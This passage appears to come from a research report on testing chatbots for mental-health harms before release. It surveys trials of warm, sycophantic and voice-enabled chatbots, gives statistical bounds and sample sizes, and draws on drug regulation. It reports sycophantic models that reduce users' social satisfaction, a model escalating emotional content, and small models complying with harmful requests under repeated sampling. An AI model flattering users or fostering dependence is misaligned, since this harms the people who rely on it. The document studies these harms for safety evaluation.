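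Human testing also takes time. Nicholls told 404 Media (*Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*) that companies are under pressure to release models quickly and that not all of them make time for this kind of testing.

### What a test report should contain

In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao played two young people, one with social anxiety and one with depression, in conversations with five chatbots. The chatbots received a good rating 89% of the time for avoiding harmful statements and misinformation, but only 39% of the time for monitoring risk. These results date from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models, but another team could run the same test because the researchers published the personas, account settings, dates and instructions for scoring all 41 items.

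Readers need to know who played the user and who graded the replies, what training they had, who employed them, and whether the graders knew which chatbot they were grading. Readers also need to know how many times the testers tried each scenario and how often two graders agreed.

Testers should measure the length of a test by the age of the account as well as the number of messages. Common Sense Media spent seven days trying to get ChatGPT to recognise that users whose accounts were registered to 19-year-olds were much younger. According to Fried, OpenAI says that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have ended before the feature could work.

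On the same 201 prompts, ChatGPT for Teens scores anywhere from 23% to 94%, depending on which kind of help counts as success. Testers should therefore choose their success criterion before they see any replies, and explain why it is right for the people who will use the product.

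## What have randomised studies of ordinary users over several weeks shown?

Clinicians who grade a chatbot's replies measure only the chatbot. To measure its effect on people, researchers need questionnaires and a comparison group. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found that around 6–8% of people had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety two to three weeks after asking a chatbot for personal advice. The rate was about the same among people who had only chatted to it about their hobbies, so the advice was probably not the cause.

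A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns participants to treatments at random. On average, the groups therefore start out alike in every respect, including those nobody measured. Any later difference between them comes from either the treatment or chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much of it chance could explain.

Without randomisation, even a long study leaves the cause uncertain. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users spent less time with people. But someone whose friendships were already fading might both feel worse and turn to an AI companion, and almost two-thirds of the users did not answer the second survey. Researchers can sometimes use a sudden outage or a staggered launch in place of randomisation,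 but not to test a version before its release.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a joint trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people finished. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (typing, speaking to a neutral voice, or speaking to a more expressive, engaging one) with three kinds of conversation (anything they liked, personal topics such as what they were grateful for, or impersonal topics such as the history of technology).

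Weekly questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with family and friends, emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use that disrupts the rest of life). The table shows differences, in points, at the end of the month, after adjusting for participants' earlier scores.

| Outcome and scale | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice | More daily use (not randomised) |
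|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | No clear difference | No clear difference | −0.05 |
| Dependence (1–5) | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The last column compares people whose daily use differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically vary.

All of these differences are small. The largest effect of the engaging voice, on dependence, is about 15% of a standard deviation, and its effect on loneliness is about 4%. The neutral voice also did slightly better than text on the same three outcomes. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but less dependent, which doesn't fit the assumption that emotional conversations make people dependent.

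The last column is the weakest evidence in the table, though it got much of the attention. Nobody assigned people to talk for longer, so loneliness during the month could have led to the extra use, even though the analysis adjusted for loneliness at the start. To learn whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomise how long people talk.

Fang and colleagues adjusted the comparisons in the other two columns for daily use, but the voice affected daily use. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. If an appealing voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, this adjustment removes part of the harm the trial was meant to detect. A developer deciding whether to launch a voice would also want the unadjusted difference, because people given the voice will also use it for longer.

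By the end of the month, people in all groups were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays or the season could explain these changes, since everyone in the trial used a chatbot.

One of the larger differences came from an exploratory analysis. People whose assigned voice sounded like the opposite gender ended up 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more dependent. The researchers assigned voices at random, which makes this comparison better than most exploratory ones. But they tested many characteristics, and some would look important by chance, so the finding deserves its own trial.

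### Making a chatbot warmer

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, helped run a trial with finer control over the chatbot's behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this behaviour, then added or subtracted varying amounts of it while the model wrote its replies. At a setting of −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it was unmodified, and at +1 it joked, confided and claimed to have feelings.

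Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of an AI model and asked them to talk to it for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether participants discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. They then compared the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

On a 100-point scale, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with a warm version were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

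Mental health did not change to match. The difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04, also compatible with no effect. The topic of conversation mattered slightly more, as people who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy.

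Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern found in addiction. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When they compare emotional conversations with a warm version to policy conversations with a cold one, the estimate is one additional person for every 11. The pattern is based on changes in people's ratings and is not a diagnosis, and the same people showed no average decline in mental health. But the result is still a reason for concern, because four weeks may be too short for attachment to cause harm.

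The most useful finding for developers may be that attachment peaked at a setting of +0.5 and fell at +1, where the model probably seemed overbearing. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 real models on the same scale, and the typical 2025 model scored 0.28. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is safe because it is less effusive than a companion chatbot.

### Advice and flattery

Luettgau and colleagues, also at the institute, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships, with different instructions to the model, and a ninth discussed hobbies. At follow-up, 76% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% in the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

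The advice did not make them happier. Wellbeing was slightly lower than in the hobby group straight after the conversation, by 0.09 on the study's combined score, and the difference had almost vanished by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely to follow advice and would have improved anyway.

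These results show that people act on the advice, which makes its quality more important. Each person had only one conversation, so the results provide little evidence about repeated use.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied repeated advice from chatbots in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, often about questionable choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

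People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They also became relatively more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot instead of to friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. Of the four main outcomes the researchers fixed in advance, only the preference for the chatbot's advice changed, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The trial is therefore moderate evidence that flattery has a small negative social effect, which had very little evidence before.

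In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions and 55% chose the sycophantic one. A company that chose between versions by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the one that leaves users less satisfied with their friends. Kirk and colleagues' finding that warmth loses much of its appeal after 20 conversations also suggests that users' first preferences are an unreliable basis for this choice.

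### Choosing the comparison

The choice of control group can change whether a chatbot appears to help. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), 517 people set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no support. Two weeks later, the AI group had made more progress than the group with no support, by a third of a standard deviation, but not significantly more than the questionnaire group. A company could truthfully advertise the first result even though a questionnaire might work about as well.

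A different daily activity is a good control for testing whether the conversation itself matters, because both groups get a routine and the researchers' attention. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity affected their relationships. Four weeks after the trial, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

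This is fair evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. But the trial was small enough to miss modest effects, and people who accept a companion for a study may differ from those who seek one out. Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, but their social health scores were no different. Relying only on people's own reports of whether the chatbot helped would have been misleading.

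Journalling is another possible control. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either with GPT-4o or in a journal-style form. Those who used GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans. It is unclear whether this is a harm, because GPT-4o might have unsettled people who had chosen well or helped others notice that they had chosen badly. The researchers would need to decide before the trial which change would count as worse.

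None of these comparisons shows what life would be like without AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomised 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 services. The 14-day group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

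Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Some said they had started asking family or colleagues for things they would normally have asked AI for, such as recipes. This suggests that a chatbot can reduce social contact even if none of its replies is affectionate, an effect that no test of its replies would detect.

The trial has weaknesses that could exaggerate the effect. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. The 14-day group could also earn $80 for abstaining, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. That may be why 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results after adjusting for dropout, though no adjustment can fully account for unmeasured differences in who left.

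Withdrawal designs will become more useful as people who have never used AI get harder to find. But they test the effect of AI use as a whole, while a developer about to replace one version with another needs to compare those two versions, ideally with a non-inferiority test.

Kirk and colleagues' results show how such a test might work. Suppose the developer had decided that a loss of more than 0.1 standard deviations in emotional health was unacceptable. The warm versions would pass, because the confidence interval rules out a loss greater than 0.05. Emotional conversations would narrowly fail, because their interval extends to a loss of 0.11. The warm versions also made people more attached, so the developer would need a margin for attachment too. Adding a group with no chatbot would show whether both versions were harmful.

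### Who takes part and who leaves

The large trials recruited members of the general public through online research panels. Such samples include some people with depression or anxiety, but few in crisis.

Most of these studies did not include adolescents. *I am here for you* (2025) found that adolescents trusted a chatbot more and felt closer to it when it used warm, friend-like language than when it stressed that it was not human. Those who preferred the warm style tended to report more stress and worse relationships with family and friends. The study measured their reactions to the chatbot but did not track how they fared over the following weeks. Its findings are a good reason to run a longer trial with adolescents.

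Paid participants also use chatbots differently from people who seek them out. Fang and colleagues paid participants $100 for completing the study and asked them to use the chatbot for five minutes a day. They averaged 5.3 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged 28. We therefore can't learn much from the trial about someone who chooses to talk to a companion chatbot for three hours every night because nobody else is awake.

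Dropout was the most serious weakness of that trial. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 61% were missing from the final sample of 981, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row or sent too few messages. Someone who stopped using a chatbot because it upset them would therefore be left out of the results. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of the people who had at least one conversation and allowed one missed session a week, so their null results are more trustworthy.

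The models were also old by the time the results came out. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a much smaller model than the leading ones, because they needed access to its internal activity. None of these trials can be used to certify a current product. The findings about warmth, flattery and voice are more likely to hold for newer models, which can have the same features, but somebody should test that assumption.

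### Enrolling people at risk

Researchers have an ethical reason to keep vulnerable people out of these trials: it would be hard to justify assigning someone with a history of psychosis to a deliberately sycophantic chatbot for a month. Luettgau and colleagues limited their trial to one conversation, in a general sample, partly on ethical grounds.

Leaving vulnerable people out of a trial protects them only until the product launches. After that, they can use it without a consent form, a comparison group or anyone checking on them. If the trial enrolled only healthy people, the first evidence of how the product affects everyone else will come from this unmonitored use.

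A reasonable compromise would be to randomly assign at-risk people who already use a chatbot either to continue with the current version or to try one that its developer has good reason to think is safer. Nobody would then get a chatbot that the researchers expected to be worse than their usual one. This design cannot measure how much damage a carelessly designed chatbot would do, but a developer doesn't need to know that before releasing a carefully designed one.

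Taking the chatbot away may also be unsafe. A person who relies on it every night might find two weeks without it distressing, and Zhao and colleagues enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A trial with more dependent users would need to let them stop early and give them someone to call.

The existing trials used several safeguards. Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. The researchers also debriefed participants every week and held a longer debriefing at the end, with information about relationships with AI. Fang and colleagues offered mental health resources with every survey and watched for extreme use, but saw none.

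Luettgau and colleagues checked every reply before the participant saw it. With help from clinicians and other professionals, they had trained a small model to recognise harmful advice, and GPT-4o rewrote any reply the small model flagged. Without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply, according to a later review.

Safeguards like this one change what the trial measures. The participants used GPT-4o with a filter that the public did not have, so the absence of lasting harm is evidence about the filtered version. Such safeguards are still worth using, particularly with vulnerable people, provided that the report includes how often the filter was triggered. A developer could also avoid the problem by releasing the filter with the product. For people at higher risk, a button is probably not enough, because someone who is becoming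 manic may feel wonderful and see no reason to press it. A clinician would need to contact them regularly and have the authority to end their participation.

### Fitting a trial into a release cycle

Four weeks is short compared with the several months that often separate major versions. Zhao and colleagues' second wave, with 520 people, took five weeks, including the follow-up survey two weeks after the main study ended. Recruitment through online panels is quick, and a developer could prepare the questionnaires and analysis while the model is still in training.

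The harder problem is keeping the model unchanged throughout the trial. Developers often adjust a model until shortly before launch. A trial that begins after the last adjustment delays the release by at least a month, while one that begins earlier tests a version that nobody will use. Small differences between the tested and released versions might not matter, but a developer would have to show this, for example by checking that both behave alike on simulated and replayed conversations.

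*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a shorter study by Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some of the chatbots used personal information, either from a survey or from earlier conversations. Many of the changes in how people saw the chatbot, including how close they felt to it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation. The two-day pilot, with 119 people, did what a pre-release test should do. The researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial.

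But Kirk and colleagues would have got the wrong impression if they had stopped their trial after five days, because the warm versions still had most of their initial appeal after a week. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had given up AI felt more competent and autonomous than the control group only at the follow-up, two weeks after they could use it again. A short trial can show that a chatbot upsets people quickly, but it cannot rule out effects that take a month to appear, just as a four-week trial cannot rule out effects that take a year.

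Developers could make longer trials practical by testing features instead of every version. Memory, a new voice or a romantic persona may stay in a product through several models, so a three-month trial of the feature could still be relevant when it ends. Developers could also repeat Kirk and colleagues' experiment with a current model to learn how much attachment each degree of warmth produces. A quick behavioural test could then measure the warmth of each new version before release. A version would need its own trial if its warmth was close to the level that produced the most attachment, or outside the range tested.

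## How much testing does it take to detect a rare harm?

Even the largest of these trials, with 2,302 people split between nine groups, would probably miss a harm that affects one user in a thousand. Simulating conversations costs much less than testing with people, but a few thousand simulations can still miss a failure that would happen every day in a product with millions of users. Before running a test, a developer can calculate the rarest failure it could detect.

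### What a clean test can show

Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction p of conversations, independently of whether it failed in others. The chance that n conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one conversation in 10,000 fails, a test of 810 conversations, the number in SIM-VAIL, will miss the problem about 92% of the time (0.9999⁸¹⁰ ≈ 0.92).

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

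(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a formula that allows other levels of confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The bound also rises if the test finds any failures.

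| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Bound for 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.26% |

If a million suicidal users each had one conversation a week, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a week.

The calculation assumes that the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no events" reported to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a judge misses 20% of failures, roughly the share that VERA-MH's judges missed, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or 0.125% for 3,000 conversations.

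The measured rate of a harm also depends on which conversations the tester counts. The three missed cases of self-harm in the Ash audit were 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations but 0.38% of the 800 that the judge had flagged, according to *Beyond Simulations*. The audit found no missed cases of suicide risk. If all 20,000 conversations are counted, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20,000, or 0.015%. If only the conversations with any risk of suicide or self-harm are counted, of which the audit identified at most 536, the bound is at least 0.56%, about 37 times as high.

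### Repeated runs of one persona

SIM-VAIL's 810 conversations came from 270 pairings of a simulated user with a chatbot, each run three times. A second run of the same pairing tends to resemble the first, so it adds less information than a conversation with a new persona would. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of runs per pairing and the ICC is the intraclass correlation between runs. Weilnhammer and colleagues measured an ICC of 0.75, so the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5. The 810 conversations therefore carry about as much information as 810/2.5 = 324 independent ones.

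More repeats of each pairing would hardly help. With 100 runs of each, the study would have had 27,000 conversations but only as much information as about 359 independent ones. Testers who can run more conversations should therefore write more personas.

The bound for any one chatbot is much looser. Each had 90 conversations, equivalent to about 36 independent ones, so even if a chatbot failed in none of them, its true failure rate could be as high as about 8%. This figure is rough because the ICC describes scores across all nine chatbots and might be different for failures by a single chatbot.

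Sending the same message repeatedly is more useful for learning how a chatbot responds to that particular message. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a fraudulent email, to five small language models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests when asked once. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had complied at least once with 74% of them and Qwen with 64%.

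### How many people a trial needs

The rule of three is of little use for harms that also occur without the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the upper bound on the rate of those problems would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even if the drug was harmless, so they added a comparison group. A chatbot trial needs a comparison group for the same reason.

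Researchers usually choose a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. They also usually choose 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. These choices produce the factor (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84 in the formulas below. For an event that each person either has or does not have, the number of people needed in each group is

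n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. Suppose 0.15% of people would harm themselves during a trial of the old version of a chatbot, and 0.30% during a trial of the new one. The trial needs about 15,600 people per group, although the new version doubles the risk. It would expect about 23 people to harm themselves in one group and 47 in the other.

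For an average score on a questionnaire, the formula is

n = 2 × 7.84 / d²,

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group, and halving the difference quadruples the number.

Averages dilute harm that falls on a few people. If a chatbot makes 1% of its users worse by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 standard deviations. A trial in the general population would need about 627,000 people per group to detect it.

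Researchers can reduce the required sample size by adjusting for how people scored at the start. If the first and last scores correlate at 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves it to 320,000 people per group, which is still far too many for an ordinary trial.

When the harm is severe, counting the people who get clearly worse can require fewer participants than comparing averages. Suppose a chatbot makes 1% of users worse by three standard deviations. Detecting the change in the average would take about 17,400 people per group. If 7% of people would have become clearly worse anyway, detecting a rise to 8% would take about 10,900 per group.

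### Antidepressants and suicidal thoughts

The same calculation applies to drug testing. *Population Exposure* (1995), a European Medicines Agency (EMA) guideline on drugs for long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions, anticipates that about 1,500 people will have taken such a drug before approval. Their data are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

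The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem when it examined whether antidepressants made young people suicidal. It pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials of nine antidepressants in over 4,400 children and adolescents, who were treated for 4 to 16 weeks. According to the resulting warning (PsychiatryOnline, 2004), suicidal thinking or behaviour occurred in 4% of patients on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo, and no patients died by suicide.

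The formula above shows why the FDA had to pool the trials. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 people per group, but the average trial had only about 183 patients in total. If half of them took the drug, a typical trial would have had about four cases in the drug group and two in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even the pooled trials were too small to show whether the drugs caused deaths. If about 2,200 patients took an antidepressant and none died by suicide, the true rate could still have been as high as 3/2,200, or 0.14%. Pooling more trials only partly helps. The FDA's later analysis of adults covered 372 trials and nearly 100,000 people, according to the medical publisher MDedge, but included only eight suicides. Even a seven-to-one split between groups of equal size would not have been statistically significant.

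Pooled estimates also depend on which trials the researchers include. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* describes an analysis by Bridge and colleagues that found an increase of about 0.7 percentage points, or one additional case for every 143 young people treated. Trials usually exclude acutely suicidal people, as *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* points out, so even a very large pool may contain few of the patients at highest risk.

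More than twenty years later, regulators and psychiatrists are still debating how to describe the risk. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) concludes that the evidence shows no increase in suicide deaths among younger people. The same month, the UK's medicines regulator announced a new boxed warning in patient leaflets that directs readers to information on suicidal thoughts and behaviour (MHRA, 2026). Both positions could be reasonable, since a drug can increase suicidal thoughts without measurably increasing deaths.

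Warnings can also do harm. Howell's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* describes a 2024 review that found the FDA's warnings may have reduced mental health care and increased suicide deaths. A developer could make a similar mistake if it responded to a small rise in reported suicidal thoughts by stopping its chatbot from discussing distress.

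### Studying people at higher risk

An enriched sample deliberately includes more of the people whom a product is likely to harm. In the earlier example, a chatbot harmed 1% of users by half a standard deviation. If researchers could recruit a sample in which 20% of people were vulnerable, the average effect would rise from 0.005 to 0.1 standard deviations. The number of participants needed would fall from 627,000 per group to 1,570. If everyone in the trial were vulnerable, 63 per group would be enough.

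EAGLES, a large trial of varenicline and bupropion, two drugs that help people stop smoking, used an enriched sample. *Tobacco use disorder in patients with other mental disorders* reports that the trial included 8,144 smokers with and without mental disorders and found no significant increase in psychiatric side effects from either drug. This is good evidence against a large effect, but the trial's four groups had only about 2,000 people each. If 4% of the placebo group had such a side effect, the trial could reliably detect only a rise to at least about 5.9%.

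An enriched sample can still leave out the people at greatest risk. *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* explains that EAGLES enrolled psychiatric patients only if they were clinically stable. A chatbot trial would probably need the same restriction for ethical reasons. The developer also couldn't calculate the rate of harm among ordinary users from the trial's results without knowing how many of those users were vulnerable.

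Red-teaming enriches a test in a similar way, because it makes failures more common, but it usually gives no way to work back to the ordinary failure rate. Angell and colleagues solve this problem with a technique called importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, then give each harmful reply less weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ hᵢ × (pᵢ/qᵢ).

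Here k is the number of replies, and hᵢ is 1 if reply i is harmful and 0 if not. The original model would write reply i with probability pᵢ, and the altered model with probability qᵢ. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. Angell and colleagues could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

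Developers have the access to their own models that this method requires. But the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ can become extremely large or small over a long text, such as a conversation with many replies, so the method may not work well for harms that develop slowly. Angell and colleagues also found that innocuous rewording could change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so testers would still need to try many different messages.

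In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test instead. They estimate how likely each test message is to produce a bad reply, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extend it to a much larger number of messages. When they used 900 messages to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

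The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer about a problem that a small beta test would miss, but not to show that a failure rate is below a strict limit. They also depend on real messages resembling the test messages, which is doubtful for people in distress.

### Counting more common events

Researchers can also measure something that happens more often than the harm they most fear, as the FDA did when it counted suicidal thoughts and behaviour instead of deaths. For a chatbot, they might measure lost sleep, missed contact with friends or a new plan to self-harm. However, a change in one of these measures may not lead to a change in the rarer harm.

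Another option is to combine several events into one outcome. EAGLES counted any of 16 kinds of psychiatric event, as *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES* describes. How the outcome is defined can change the conclusion. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation* found that bupropion significantly increased psychiatric side effects, even though over 95% of its data came from EAGLES, which had found no significant increase. The review suggests the results may differ because it counted events of any severity, while EAGLES's main analysis counted only moderate and severe ones.

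Counting mild events along with serious ones makes the total larger, but if a chatbot increased brief irritation while reducing serious crises, the combined figure would look worse.

Pooling trials would be easier if companies used the same questionnaires and definitions. Ten trials with 1,560 people per group would together reach the 15,600 per group needed to detect self-harm doubling from 0.15% to 0.30%. But the pooled result would be an average across ten products or versions, so it could fail to show that one of them was dangerous.

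### Comparing a new version with the old one

A new version passes a non-inferiority test if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the old one excludes a loss as large as the margin, Δ. If the two versions are really equally good, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = 2 × 7.84 / Δ² per group,

with Δ in standard deviations. A margin of 0.1 requires about 1,570 people per group, and a margin of 0.05 about 6,270.

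The same approach works for simulated conversations. If both versions fail in 1% of conversations and the margin is half a percentage point, the developer needs about 6,200 independent conversations per version. VERA-MH's costs imply roughly $1.10 per conversation, so the comparison would cost about $14,000. Running the same personas on both versions could reduce the number of conversations needed, but the developer would still need many different personas.

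Losses smaller than the margin can still add up over several releases. In a trial with 100,000 people per group and a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, a version that was 0.08 worse than the one before would almost always pass, and five such releases in a row would produce a total loss of 0.4. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

The choice of margin is a value judgement, and rare harms make it harder. Even a margin of 0.1 percentage points for self-harm would allow up to 1,000 additional cases among a million users, but halving that margin would quadruple the sample needed.

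### Releasing to some users first

A company with 100 million users can run trials that would be impossible with recruited volunteers. In a staged release, it gives the new version to one randomly chosen group of users and keeps another on the old version. With 627,000 people in each group, just over 1% of its users in total, the company could in principle detect an average effect as small as 0.005 standard deviations.

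The company would still have to measure what happened to users. Software can count how often they mention loneliness, but most outcomes require a survey. If only 5% of users answered, the company would need to invite about 12.5 million people per group. Dropout could also bias the comparison, as in the smaller trials.

Suicide would remain too rare to study this way. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* gives an average international rate of 13 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a one-month study would need about 2.2 million people per group to detect a doubling, and about 152 million per group to detect a 10% rise. The company would also need access to death records, since it usually can't tell why someone has stopped using their account.

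Staged release first tries a new version on a limited number of the public, so it is not pre-deployment testing. Its main advantage is limiting how many people a bad version can reach. In the example where self-harm rises from 0.15% to 0.30%, a first stage of 15,600 people would lead to about 23 additional cases, compared with 150,000 over the same period if the version were released to 100 million people at once.

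The company can also keep some users on the old version for several months to look for slower effects. If the new version is safer, those users are exposed to more harm in the meantime, so the company needs a rule for ending the comparison early. Checking the results repeatedly raises the overall risk of a false alarm, to about 14% with five checks at the usual 5% level. A stricter threshold at each check would bring the risk back to 5%, but the company might prefer a few unnecessary pauses to a slower response when the harm is real.

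## What evidence do regulators ask of drugs and digital therapeutics, and how much of it carries over?

A company that releases a new chatbot in stages chooses its own margin, sample size and stopping rule. Makers of drugs and digital therapeutics (software intended to treat a diagnosed condition and regulated as a medical device) have to justify such choices to a regulator before selling their products. Some of the rules for these products would work well for a general-purpose chatbot, but others would make little sense.

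### From drug trials to device law

Drug companies usually test a new drug in three phases before approval. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what doses they can tolerate. In phase 2, they try it in up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and at what dose. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Phase 4 studies follow approval, when many more people take the drug and rarer harms appear. Chatbot developers have almost nothing like the early phases. The closest example is Kirk and colleagues' comparison of five levels of warmth.

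Under US law, software is a medical device if its makers intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025). Their intent can show in what they say about the product, its design, or how they distribute it. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" for moments of anxiety.

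Apps that offer the same breathing exercise can therefore differ in legal status. An app that offers it to anyone who wants to relax is a wellness product. An app that uses it to help diagnosed patients keep up their coping skills may be a device that the FDA chooses not to regulate. If an app claims that the exercise treats panic disorder, its maker probably needs the FDA's permission to sell the app.

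The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Class II devices often have to meet "special controls", which are requirements written for one kind of device. Class III devices are the riskiest. Devices that need a review have three main routes to market.

| Route | For which devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High-risk devices | The device is safe and effective in its own right |
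| De Novo | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | Suitable controls can make this kind of device reasonably safe and effective |
| 510(k) | Low- to moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | The device is as safe and effective as the existing one |

The regulation 21 CFR 882.5801 sets the special controls for computerised behavioural therapy. The maker must provide clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder, and must validate that model as the app delivers it. The maker must also document and test the software and analyse what could go wrong. The labelling must warn that the app is not a standalone therapy and does not replace medication.

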